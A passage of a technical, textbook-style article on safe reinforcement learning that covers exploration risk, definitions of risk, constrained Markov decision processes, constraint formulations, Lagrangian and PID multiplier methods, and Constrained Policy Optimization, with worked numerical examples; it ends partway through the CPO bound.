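# Safe reinforcement learning: constraints, risk-sensitive criteria and safe exploration

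## What makes reinforcement learning unsafe, and what would count as safe?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it comes to favour the actions that have earned the most reward. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go, and engineers have applied the method to robots, data-centre cooling and medical treatment. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks in which some errors break machines or hurt people, so the agent must learn to avoid those errors without making each one first.

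### The learning problem

Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

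For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might have to cross a landing from its dock to a dirty rug, with an open staircase along one side. If we divide the landing into squares, the state is the square the robot is on, and the actions are moves in four directions. The transition probabilities give the chance of each move leading to each square, including by an occasional slip. Each move earns a reward of −1, so quicker crossings score better, and a fall down the stairs earns −100 and ends the attempt.

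A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. One attempt from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of its discounted rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. Slips and random choices make the return vary from one episode to the next, so the usual objective is the expected return, the average over all the episodes that could occur under the policy.

Many algorithms work by estimating Q-values. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy would only have to pick the action with the highest one. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates these values from experience. After each move the agent corrects one entry in its table:

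Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and α is 0.5. The robot stands beside the stairs, moves towards them and falls. No state follows, so the estimate for that move becomes 0 + 0.5 × (−100 − 0) = −50. A second fall from the same square would take it to −75. The entry cannot change until the robot has made the move, and a fall from one square does not change the entries for neighbouring squares.

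### Danger from exploration

An agent has to explore, which means trying actions that look inferior, because its early estimates are mostly wrong. The common methods are simple. An ε-greedy agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently estimates to be best. A softmax agent gives every action some probability, higher for actions with higher estimated values. When the action is a continuous quantity such as a motor speed, the agent can add Gaussian noise, drawing the action from a bell curve centred on the one it currently estimates to be best.

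With ε at 0.1 and four possible moves, the robot has a one in 40 chance of driving at the stairs on each step it takes beside them. Over ten such steps, the chance of a fall is about 22 per cent, and it stays the same after every fall unless someone lowers ε. Softmax selects the fatal move less often once that move's estimated value has dropped, but before the first fall the estimates give no basis for treating it differently from the others.

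García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions". Their example is a helicopter learning to hover, which can crash constantly under ε-greedy exploration. More purposeful exploration may be no safer. R-max, for example, assigns the highest possible value to states the agent does not yet know, which sends the agent straight to them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, adds that following one exploratory plan over many steps could do more harm than acting randomly, since consistently following a bad plan can lead to worse states.

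The proof that Q-learning finds the right values requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, including fatal ones. Conventional algorithms also assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this assumption fails in many practical applications, because an agent cannot recover on its own after a catastrophe. Removing the randomness from the agent's choice of actions does not solve the problem. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that while the agent is uncertain how the system responds, the consequences of any action are uncertain too, so every interaction is in some sense exploratory.

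Most training happens in simulators, where a crash does no harm. This can greatly reduce the number of dangerous trials but probably cannot eliminate them. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect good simulators to be hard to build for very complex systems and for tasks that centre on people, and they think this will push training into the real world. García and Fernández note that heavy optimisation in a simulator also tends to exploit the simulator's simplifications, so the resulting policy performs worse than expected on the real robot.

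### Danger from averages

Now suppose that training is over and the robot makes no random moves. The route along the stairs takes 10 moves, but the floor is polished and the robot slips over the edge in one crossing out of 1,000. A detour takes 14 moves and is safe. Without discounting, the expected return is about −10.1 by the stairs and −14 by the detour. An agent that maximises expected return will therefore take the stairs route and keep falling at that rate, which is the correct choice by the criterion its designers gave it. To make the detour the better option, the designers would have to raise the penalty for a fall above roughly 4,000, and they could calculate that number only if they already knew how often the robot slips.

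This objective is called risk-neutral because it depends only on the mean of the return, not on its spread or tails. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason why safety is more than another reward term, since a violation may be rare and still catastrophic.

Exploration and averaging are separate sources of danger, and a standard classroom exercise isolates the danger from exploration. An agent crosses a grid with a cliff along one edge, receiving −1 per move and −100 for a fall. It chooses a random action with probability ε = 0.1, and it never slips. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest route, which runs along the cliff edge, so the agent keeps falling when it moves at random. A related algorithm, Sarsa, updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, including random ones. It learns a longer route away from the edge and collects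 more reward during training. Every fall in this grid comes from exploration, so the falls stop if ε shrinks to zero. On the polished landing, by contrast, the agent still falls after exploration has stopped.

### Three different aims

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable system performance, to respect safety constraints, or both, "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Because of the "and/or", the definition covers methods that prevent damage during training as well as methods that destroy robots in training but end with a safe policy. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set the stricter goal of satisfying the constraints during both training and deployment, though they acknowledge that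 the algorithms often do so only approximately.

It helps to keep three aims apart: a safe final policy, few violations during training, and no violation ever.

Much of the research up to 2015 was aimed only at a safe final policy. García and Fernández observe that the exploration strategy then matters little for safety, which is reasonable when all the training takes place in a simulator. Someone still has to decide whether the finished policy is good enough to use. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) treats this as a separate statistical decision, made after training, for controllers of industrial processes. Approving a bad controller can cause safety violations, while declining to approve a good one only means falling back on the conventional controller.

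Keeping violations few during training is a different goal, and measuring it requires counting violations as they happen. Unsafe events are recorded by a signal called the cost, which is separate from the reward. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the average cost over all of training, along with the return and cost of the final policy. They also want the count to cover everything the agent did, not just separate test runs.

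An algorithm can learn to meet a safety constraint yet violate it for a long stretch of training. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) compared three algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 5 million training steps. Two existing algorithms, Constrained Policy Optimization and LAMBDA, took roughly 1.5 million steps to meet the safety constraint, while the new algorithm, CERL, met it throughout. However, the experimenters measured this by freezing the policy after each round of training and averaging its cost over ten episodes. CERL therefore kept its estimated average cost within the limit, but individual accidents could still have occurred.

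A stricter requirement is that no violation ever occurs. In the formulation that Wachi and colleagues describe, the cost must stay below a threshold with probability 1 at every step, even while the agent is still learning. They mention planetary exploration and medical treatment as uses that call for it. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm with a torque limit, where exceeding the limit once can permanently damage the hardware. Limiting the average number of violations would not prevent this, because a limit of one unsafe step per episode, on average, permits nine clean episodes and a tenth with ten unsafe steps. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announces a set of test environments, describes the goal of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

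Algorithms designed to meet this strict standard do not always do so. In the simulated tests of *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), conventional methods broke the constraint repeatedly, especially early in training. Sauté RL, a method built for constraints that must hold with certainty, was much safer but still broke the constraint in some episodes, and its reward dropped sharply during training. The paper's own method, MASE, satisfied the constraint. An agent that starts with no knowledge of its task cannot meet the standard, because it must enter a dangerous state before it can identify it as dangerous.

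Success at one aim is weak evidence of success at another. A robot may learn to avoid the stairs only after many falls. Conversely, a robot that a person always catches at the edge will never fall during training, but it may still drive over the edge on the first day the person is away.

### What "risk" has meant

The aims above concern when an agent must be safe, and leave open what it must be safe from. Researchers have used at least five meanings of risk:

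- Variance: the return differs widely from one episode to the next.
- Worst outcome: the lowest return the policy could produce is very low, however unlikely it may be.
- Error states: someone has labelled certain states unsafe, and the risk is the probability of entering one.
- Irreversibility: the agent may end up somewhere it cannot get back from.
- Unfamiliarity: the agent is in a state unlike those it knows, where it cannot tell what its actions will do.

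A policy can be safe under one of these meanings and unsafe under another. García and Fernández reproduce a small grid problem by Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki in which reaching a goal earns 1, everything else earns 0, and entering an error state ends the episode. Moves go in the wrong direction with probability 0.21. A policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance there than one that heads for the goals, and every policy has the same worst outcome. Measuring risk by variance or by worst outcome would therefore not reveal that the first policy is dangerous.

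Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel proposed in 2012 that an agent is safe if it can always return, which is a sensible rule of thumb for a robot exploring rough ground. Ray and colleagues object that this rule forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones. The definition that Alexander Hans and colleagues used in 2008 avoids this problem by relying on error states, but *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Gu, Yang and colleagues, notes that a person has to label them. Researchers have not settled on one definition, so two methods may produce very different policies that both count as "safe", which makes it hard to compare the methods on a common test.

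### Two branches of methods

García and Fernández divide the methods into two branches. The first changes what the agent optimises. The agent may maximise its worst-case return, balance return against a measure of risk, or maximise return subject to constraints; a few methods use other criteria from finance. The second keeps the same objective but changes how the agent explores. The agent may draw on outside knowledge (initial information about the task, a set of demonstrations or a teacher's advice), or use a measure of risk to guide its choice of actions.

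The choice of branch affects which aim can be achieved. When the objective includes a measure of risk, the agent usually has to learn that measure from experience. According to García and Fernández, most such methods require the agent to visit risky situations repeatedly until the estimate is correct. A teacher can protect the agent from the first step onward if the teacher recognises danger in time. A risk measure that the agent must learn does not provide this early protection, even when it is used only to guide exploration.

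The survey acknowledges that the boundary between its branches is blurred. Any change to the objective also changes what the agent tries, and constraints could arguably belong to either branch, since the agent still maximises the same return but has fewer policies to choose from. The classification also dates from a time when comparatively few methods had handled tasks in which both the states and the actions are continuous or very numerous. The balance among the approaches has since shifted. Kushwaha and colleagues call constraints the prevalent formalism of recent years, usually in the form of a constrained Markov decision process, which adds one or more costs, each with a limit, to an ordinary Markov decision process.

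## How can a safety requirement be written as a constraint?

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with k costs, each with its own limit dᵢ, the agent has to find the policy π that solves

maximise R(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for i = 1, …, k

Here R(π) is the expected return under the policy, and Cᵢ(π) is the expected total of cost i, which is added up over an episode in the same way as the reward. A policy that keeps to every limit is feasible, and the agent looks for the feasible policy with the highest expected return. If the robot vacuum cleaner incurs a cost of 1 for each bump into the furniture, a limit of 2 allows at most two bumps per crossing on average. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

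### An example with two actions

Suppose each episode consists of a single choice between a risky action, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, and a cautious action, with a reward of 2 and a cost of 0. The limit on expected cost is 1.

If the agent takes the risky action with probability p, its expected reward is 2 + 8p and its expected cost is 4p. With expected cost limited to 1, p can be at most 1/4, so the best policy takes the risky action a quarter of the time and earns 4 on average. Its expected cost exactly meets the limit, but on average one episode in four incurs a cost of 4, four times the limit.

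### Why cost stays apart from reward

In the example, no fixed penalty leads the agent specifically to the policy the designer wanted, although subtracting a penalty from the reward would be simpler because it leaves an ordinary Markov decision process. With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, the risky action is worth 10 − 4λ. If λ is below 2, the agent always takes the risky action and its expected cost is 4. If λ is above 2, it always takes the cautious action and earns 2. At exactly 2, both actions and every mixture of them are worth the same, so the agent has no reason to choose the risky action exactly a quarter of the time. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives another example in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the constrained optimum.

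Ray and colleagues object to penalties on more practical grounds. A designer who knows how safe the system must be cannot determine before training which penalty will make it that safe. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. In a CMDP the designer states the requirement directly, as the limit on cost. Ray and colleagues also conjecture that a separate cost will transfer better between tasks. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for another, but a cost for striking a person applies whatever the robot is building.

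Penalties work better if the agent can see how much cost it has accumulated. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and penalises episodes that exceed the limit. It proves that if the penalty is large enough, every optimal policy satisfies the original constraint on expected cost. However, the policy may be more cautious than the constraint requires. In the two-action example, a risky episode exceeds the limit by 3, so any penalty above 8/3 per unit of excess makes the agent always choose the cautious action. It then earns 2, when it could have earned 4 and still satisfied the constraint.

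### Seven formulations

A limit on expected total cost is only one way to write the requirement. Wachi and colleagues compare seven formulations, which all maximize expected return and differ only in the constraint. In the table, c(sₜ, aₜ) is the cost at step t, U is a set of unsafe states, sums run over the steps of an episode, and 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. "Almost sure" means with probability 1.

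| Constraint | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d | The discounted total cost of an episode is at most d on average |
| Unsafe states | E[Σ γᵗ 1(sₜ ∈ U)] ≤ d | The discounted number of steps in U is at most d on average |
| Joint chance constraint | P(sₜ ∈ U for some t) ≤ δ | At most a fraction δ of episodes ever enter U |
| Expected cost per step | E[c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dₜ for every t | At each step, the average cost across episodes is at most that step's limit |
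| Almost-sure cumulative cost | P(Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d) = 1 | Every episode keeps its total within d |
| Almost-sure cost per step, fixed limit | P(c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d) = 1 for every t | No step ever costs more than d |
| Almost-sure cost per step, varying limit | P(c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ dₜ) = 1 for every t | No step ever costs more than the limit for that step, as with a speed limit that changes along a road |

In the two-action example, if the limit of 1 must hold almost surely instead of in expectation, the agent can take only the cautious action, and its expected reward falls from 4 to 2. A chance constraint can lie between the two. If at most 10 per cent of episodes may have a cost above 1, the agent can take the risky action a tenth of the time, and its expected reward is 2.8. Wachi and colleagues observe more generally that almost-sure constraints usually bring more safety and less reward.

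Besides these seven formulations, some researchers limit the average cost over the worst episodes (conditional value at risk), and others write the requirement in a formal logic that can express rules about the order of events.

### How the formulations relate

If every episode's cost is at most d, the average cost is too, so an almost-sure limit implies an expected limit of the same size. The unsafe-state constraint is an expected-cost constraint in which the cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere.

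A limit on expected cost also limits how often bad episodes can occur. By Markov's inequality, if costs are never negative and average at most d, then at most a fraction d/b of episodes can have a cost of b or more. With d = 1 and b = 4, the bound is a quarter, which the best policy in the example reaches exactly. For a rare catastrophe, the bound helps little unless the limit is very small. A policy with a small expected cost can still have a substantial probability of an unsafe episode, which *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) gives as a reason to constrain that probability directly.

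Chance constraints are hard to handle because they depend on the whole episode, and many researchers replace them with something stricter that adds up step by step. The probability of entering an unsafe state at least once cannot exceed the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states:

P(sₜ ∈ U for some t) ≤ E[Σ 1(sₜ ∈ U)]

So a policy that keeps the undiscounted expected number of unsafe steps below δ also satisfies the chance constraint. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation because it rules out some policies that the chance constraint would allow. For example, a robot that gets stuck in a danger zone for 20 steps in one episode out of 100 has a 0.01 probability of an unsafe episode, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.2. If δ is 0.05, the robot meets the chance constraint but not the approximation.

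Discounting weakens the approximation because unsafe steps late in the episode count for less. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) calculate how much. They spread the allowance δ evenly over the steps of the episode and require the discounted cost to stay within the discounted allowance. Without discounting, this guarantees a probability of failure of at most δ. With a discount factor of 0.99, 101 steps and δ = 5 per cent, the bound on the probability of failure rises to about 8.6 per cent. Discounting nevertheless worked better in their experiments. A designer who needs the 5 per cent guarantee can tighten the allowance.

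A limit on the total can also become a limit on each step, if the agent keeps track of its remaining budget. The budget η starts at d, and after each step it becomes

ηₜ₊₁ = (ηₜ − c(sₜ, aₜ)) / γ

Dividing by γ corrects for the discounting of later costs. Since costs are never negative, an episode stays within its total budget exactly when no step costs more than the budget left at that point. This turns the almost-sure cumulative constraint into the per-step constraint with a varying limit, which Wachi and colleagues treat as the most general almost-sure formulation. An agent can include the remaining budget in its state and act more carefully as the budget runs low.

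Wachi and colleagues make the corresponding argument for averages, and conclude that an expected cumulative constraint can be written as an expected per-step one. This result is less useful in practice because the limit for each step is now the expected remaining budget, which depends on the policy, so a designer cannot write the limits down in advance. Fixing the limits in advance gives a different constraint. If a designer splits a budget of 1 evenly over two steps, every policy that complies also meets the total, but a policy that uses the whole budget on the first step is no longer allowed.

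### Why the best policy may be random

An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that picks one action in each state. The two-action example has no such policy under the limit on expected cost. A graph shows why, with each policy as a point, expected cost on the horizontal axis and expected return on the vertical axis. When there are finitely many states and actions, the points fill a polygon whose corners are policies that never randomise. Without a limit, some corner is always among the highest points. A cost limit removes the part of the polygon to the right of a vertical line, and the highest remaining point may lie partway along an edge, where the policy mixes the two policies at the ends of that edge. In the example, the polygon is a line segment from cost 0 and return 2 to cost 4 and return 10, and the limit cuts it at cost 1, where the return is 4.

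The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) sets out the algebra behind this picture. Let x(s, a) be the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. These shares must satisfy a balance condition for every state s′:

Σₐ x(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving there from s under action a. Apart from a constant factor, the expected return is the sum of x(s, a) r(s, a), and the expected cost is the same sum with c in place of r. The objective and all the constraints are linear in x, so the CMDP is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. To recover the policy, one divides x(s, a) by the total share for state s, which gives the probability of taking action a there.

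For long-run average costs, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with K constraints, an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves a similar bound for discounted costs. With a single cost limit, the agent only needs to randomise between two actions in one state.

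Even that much randomness may be hard to accept. According to the blog post, if chance decides what a website shows a customer or what a car does, the operator will face questions about accountability and explanation. But requiring a policy without randomness can lower the return. In the example, the agent would earn 2 instead of 4. The requirement also makes it NP-hard to determine whether any feasible policy exists, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known.

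Another odd effect of limiting an average is that what the agent may do in one state can depend on how often episodes start in a different one. The post has a two-state example in which the agent must keep a second score at 0 or above on average. Episodes that start in the right-hand state gain 1 point. An agent that starts in the left-hand state can earn extra reward with a move that loses 1 point. If all episodes start on the left, the agent may never make that move. If 60 per cent start there, it may make the move two times out of three. If half do, it may make the move every time, although the move is just as harmful in all three cases.

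Chance constraints can create an incentive to fail on purpose. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with a probability of at least 0.6 while using as little motor effort as possible. Under the usual formulation, the robot sometimes failed early on purpose to save effort and otherwise took a long, safe route. Schmid and colleagues then changed the objective to count only the effort of successful trips. Average effort on those trips fell from 21.8 to 19.7 over 1,000 simulated runs.

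They argue that the usual formulation makes sense when a violation is reversible, such as an office warming to 26 °C in summer when the target is 23 °C, but not when an aircraft crashes, because how little fuel it used no longer matters. Their change removes the reward for failing but leaves the permitted probability of failure the same, and the trips that fail may use more effort than before.

### The objections of 2015 and the later answers

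Most of the constraints García and Fernández surveyed applied to the return itself, for example a minimum expected return or a maximum variance. One of several drawbacks they saw was that such constraints measure risk poorly in most dangerous tasks. A separate cost largely avoids this problem because it can record collisions or overheating directly.

They also noted that the threshold is hard to choose and may turn out too permissive or too restrictive. Later formulations give the threshold a clearer meaning, such as the probability of a collision per episode, but someone still has to choose it. An almost-sure ban on unsafe states needs no threshold, but the designer must still define the unsafe set, and the ban may be impossible to satisfy. If every route across the landing carried some risk of a slip down the stairs, no policy would be feasible.

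The most serious safety objection to constraints was that they do not prevent fatal events in the short term, and this remains true of limits on expected total cost. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) consider such limits insufficient for most engineering systems. They write that chemical plants typically need constraints that hold at every time step, both in training and after deployment. Almost-sure per-step limits express this requirement, but they do not give the agent a way to meet it while it is still learning. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this gap in the CMDP framework.

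Among the algorithms Wachi and colleagues list that learn by interacting with their environment under an expected cumulative limit, only DOPE has a proven guarantee of safety during training. By contrast, seven of the eight entries for fixed almost-sure limits at each step have one. These guarantees rest on assumptions about what the agent knows beforehand.

Linear programming can solve problems with a limit on expected cost when the number of states is modest, although García and Fernández described many constrained problems as computationally intractable. When states are very numerous or continuous, the linear program becomes unwieldy and researchers use learning algorithms instead. Many of these adjust the penalty on cost (a Lagrange multiplier) as they learn. Stricter constraints can be hard even in small problems. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a budget that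 the agent may not exceed at any moment, and proves that finding even a near-optimal policy is NP-hard in general. If the designer tolerates a slight overrun and individual costs are not too large, an algorithm can find, in polynomial time, a policy that earns at least as much as the best one that keeps strictly to the budget.

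## How do algorithms learn while keeping costs under a limit?

When a task has too many states for linear programming, researchers usually represent the policy as a neural network, whose behaviour depends on thousands of adjustable numbers, the parameters θ. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and uses the results to estimate the policy gradient, ∇R, the direction in which a small change to θ raises the expected return fastest. It uses the same episodes to estimate the gradient of the expected cost, ∇C. The two gradients often conflict. For example, an agent that drives faster may earn more reward but also hit more obstacles. Algorithms for constrained problems differ in how they resolve this conflict and in what they guarantee about the policies the agent uses during training.

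### Putting a price on cost

The most common approach charges the agent an adjustable price λ for cost. For a policy π and a price λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

The objective L starts with the policy's return R(π), subtracts λ for each unit of cost above the limit d, and adds λ for each unit below it. The weight λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can lower L indefinitely by raising λ. If the policy complies, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves R(π). The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the best feasible policy.

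Algorithms approximate this contest by alternating two steps:

1. Policy step: hold λ fixed. Since λd is then a constant, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process with reward r − λc, and it moves θ a small distance along ∇R − λ∇C.
2. Multiplier step: estimate C(π) from recent episodes and set λ ← max(0, λ + α(C(π) − d)), where α is a step size.

The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. In the two-action example, the risky action is worth 10 − 4λ and the cautious one 2. Suppose λ starts at 0, α is 0.3, and the agent switches fully to the better action in every policy step:

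| Round | λ | Worth of risky action | Agent's choice | Expected cost (limit 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | risky | 4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 6.4 | risky | 4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.8 | risky | 4 |
| 4 | 2.7 | −0.8 | cautious | 0 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.4 | cautious | 0 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 1.6 | cautious | 0 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 2.8 | risky | 4 |

From round 3 on, the pattern repeats every four rounds. Even the right price, 2, would not make the agent keep to the right mixture of actions, so it switches between them. Over each cycle, the agent takes the risky action a quarter of the time and earns 4 on average, which is the constrained optimum. But no policy in the cycle is optimal, and one in four has an expected cost of four times the limit. The final policy therefore depends on the round in which training stops.

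### What duality guarantees

In the dual problem, the opponent sets λ first and the agent responds. The value of this problem can never be lower than the best feasible return, and if the two are equal, strong duality holds. In the example, the agent's best response to λ gives L = 10 − 3λ when λ is below 2 and L = 2 + λ when it is above. The opponent minimizes L at λ = 2, where L = 4, the same as the best feasible reward. The optimal multiplier is also the rate at which the best expected reward rises as the limit is raised, so raising the limit from 1 to 2 would increase that reward by 2, from 4 to 6.

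Strong duality for finite CMDPs follows from the linear program described earlier. Santiago Paternain and colleagues extended the result in 2019. Proofs for larger problems usually assume Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to have an expected cost strictly below the limit.

Strong duality ensures that a right multiplier exists, but not that the policies the agent tries while finding it are safe. Even with the right multiplier, an unsafe policy may score as well as the safe optimum. In the example, always taking the risky action does. The agent also starts with the wrong multiplier. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, note that convergence proofs have relied on changing the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

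Duality can also fail if the agent can choose only from a restricted set of policies. If the agent in the example cannot randomise, its best feasible reward is 2, while the dual value remains 4. A neural network of fixed size also restricts the choice, though usually far less severely.

### The multiplier as a controller

Stooke and colleagues treat the swings in cost around the limit as a control problem. The training process is the system being controlled, the cost is its output, and the multiplier is the input that should hold the cost at the limit. The usual multiplier update adds up all past excesses over the limit, which engineers call integral control. A heater controlled this way would set its power by how long and how far the room had been below the target temperature. Its power would be highest when the room reached the target, so the room would overheat. Likewise, the multiplier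 peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit, a quarter of a cycle after the cost itself peaks.

A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose the agent in the two-action example adjusts p, its probability of taking the risky action, gradually at rate η, and ignore the bounds on p. Then

dp/dt = η(8 − 4λ) and dλ/dt = α(4p − 1)

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

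d²p/dt² = −16ηα (p − 1/4)

This is the equation of a spring without friction, so p swings around 1/4 for ever. Now add to λ a second term, β(4p − 1), in proportion to the present excess. The equation becomes

d²p/dt² = −16ηα (p − 1/4) − 16ηβ dp/dt

The new term acts as friction, or damping, and p settles at 1/4. In larger problems, the curvature of the return and the cost can also provide some damping. Stooke and colleagues, building on a 1988 analysis by John Platt and Alan Barr, show that the proportional term can add damping without changing the solution.

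Their full rule is a PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ is the current excess over the limit, I is the running total of past excesses (never less than 0), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous iteration, or 0 if the cost fell. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. With K_P and K_D at 0, the rule becomes the usual one. The derivative term raises the penalty on cost while the cost is rising, even if it is still under the limit.

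Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym, where simulated robots move towards goals and incur a cost for touching hazards. The robots range from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. The researchers updated the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that keeps each update small. Under the usual multiplier rule, costs oscillated or overshot the limit in most environments. On a difficult button-pressing task for the four-legged robot, adding the proportional term damped the oscillations at all four cost limits tested, from 50 to 200 per episode.

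A larger integral gain, K_I, can also suppress the oscillation, but the agent then learns less. With K_I at 0.1 and no proportional term, the multiplier jumped between extremes between iterations, and the final return was lower. With K_I at 0.001 and a proportional term, the multiplier stayed fairly steady and the return stayed high. Stooke and colleagues also added up how far each policy exceeded the limit throughout training, without letting policies below the limit offset those above it. On four tasks, the proportional term reduced this total across the range of K_I below 0.1. The derivative term removed overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit, which would give a human supervisor more time to step in.

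The optimal multiplier also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the optimal multiplier grows tenfold too, and constants that worked before may no longer work. Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. Learning then proceeded almost identically whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

PID control reduces violations during training but cannot rule them out, because the controller responds to costs the agent has already incurred. Its benefits also vary between tasks and implementations. In *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), a point robot trained to reach goals earned a lower return with the PID version than with the plain Lagrangian version (6.4 versus 21.8) and had a higher average cost (25.1 versus 22.0, against a limit of 25). The two versions earned similar returns on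 a running task for a four-legged robot.

CSPO itself is another repair for the slow multiplier. Whenever the policy exceeds the limit, the algorithm adds to λ the correction

κ (C(π) − d) / ‖∇C‖²

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1 and ‖∇C‖ is the length of the cost gradient. This is in effect a proportional term that acts only above the limit and adjusts its own strength. If the cost is 10 over the limit and the gradient has length 5, the nearest compliant parameters are about 2 units away. If the gradient has length 0.5, they are about 20 units away. A correction strong enough for the second case would badly overshoot in the first.

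The correction disappears once the policy complies, so it does not change which policies solve the original problem. In tests on nine simulated tasks, CSPO usually returned to the limit quickly, though it moved more cautiously on steep costs. A simulated humanoid needed 6.2 rounds of training to recover where the cost was steep and 2.3 where it was flat. Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of the cost gradient become noisy when cost signals are sparse, which is a drawback for safety because serious accidents are often rare.

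### Constrained Policy Optimization

A Lagrangian method aims for a final policy that meets the cost limit, while Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) aims for a policy that nearly meets it after every update. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented CPO as the first general algorithm to guarantee this for neural network policies.

To choose a safe update, the agent needs the expected cost of a policy it has never run. CPO estimates this from the old policy's episodes by means of the cost advantage A_C(s, a). This is the extra cost the agent should expect if it takes action a in state s and then returns to the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. For the old policy πₖ and a candidate π, the estimate is

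C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

where the states come from the old policy and the actions from the candidate. Researchers call such a stand-in a surrogate. It would be exact if the states also came from the candidate, but a policy that acts differently ends up in different places. CPO therefore considers only candidates close to the old policy. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as they differ. The candidates whose average divergence is at most δ form the trust region.

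Each update then has three parts:

1. Within the trust region, find the policy with the highest surrogate return whose surrogate cost is within the limit. CPO treats return and cost as straight lines and the divergence as a quadratic, which makes the problem quick to solve.
2. Shorten the step if the estimates show that the resulting policy breaks the surrogate constraint or leaves the trust region.
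3. If the approximate problem has no solution, ignore the reward and take a recovery step in the direction that reduces cost.

CPO still uses a multiplier, but computes a new one for each update, so it cannot lag behind. In the two-action example, the agent's choice does not affect which states it visits, so the surrogate is exact. An agent that starts out mostly cautious would raise p to 1/4 and keep it there.

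In longer tasks the surrogate has an error, which Achiam and colleagues bound. If an update solves the constrained problem, the new policy satisfies

C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

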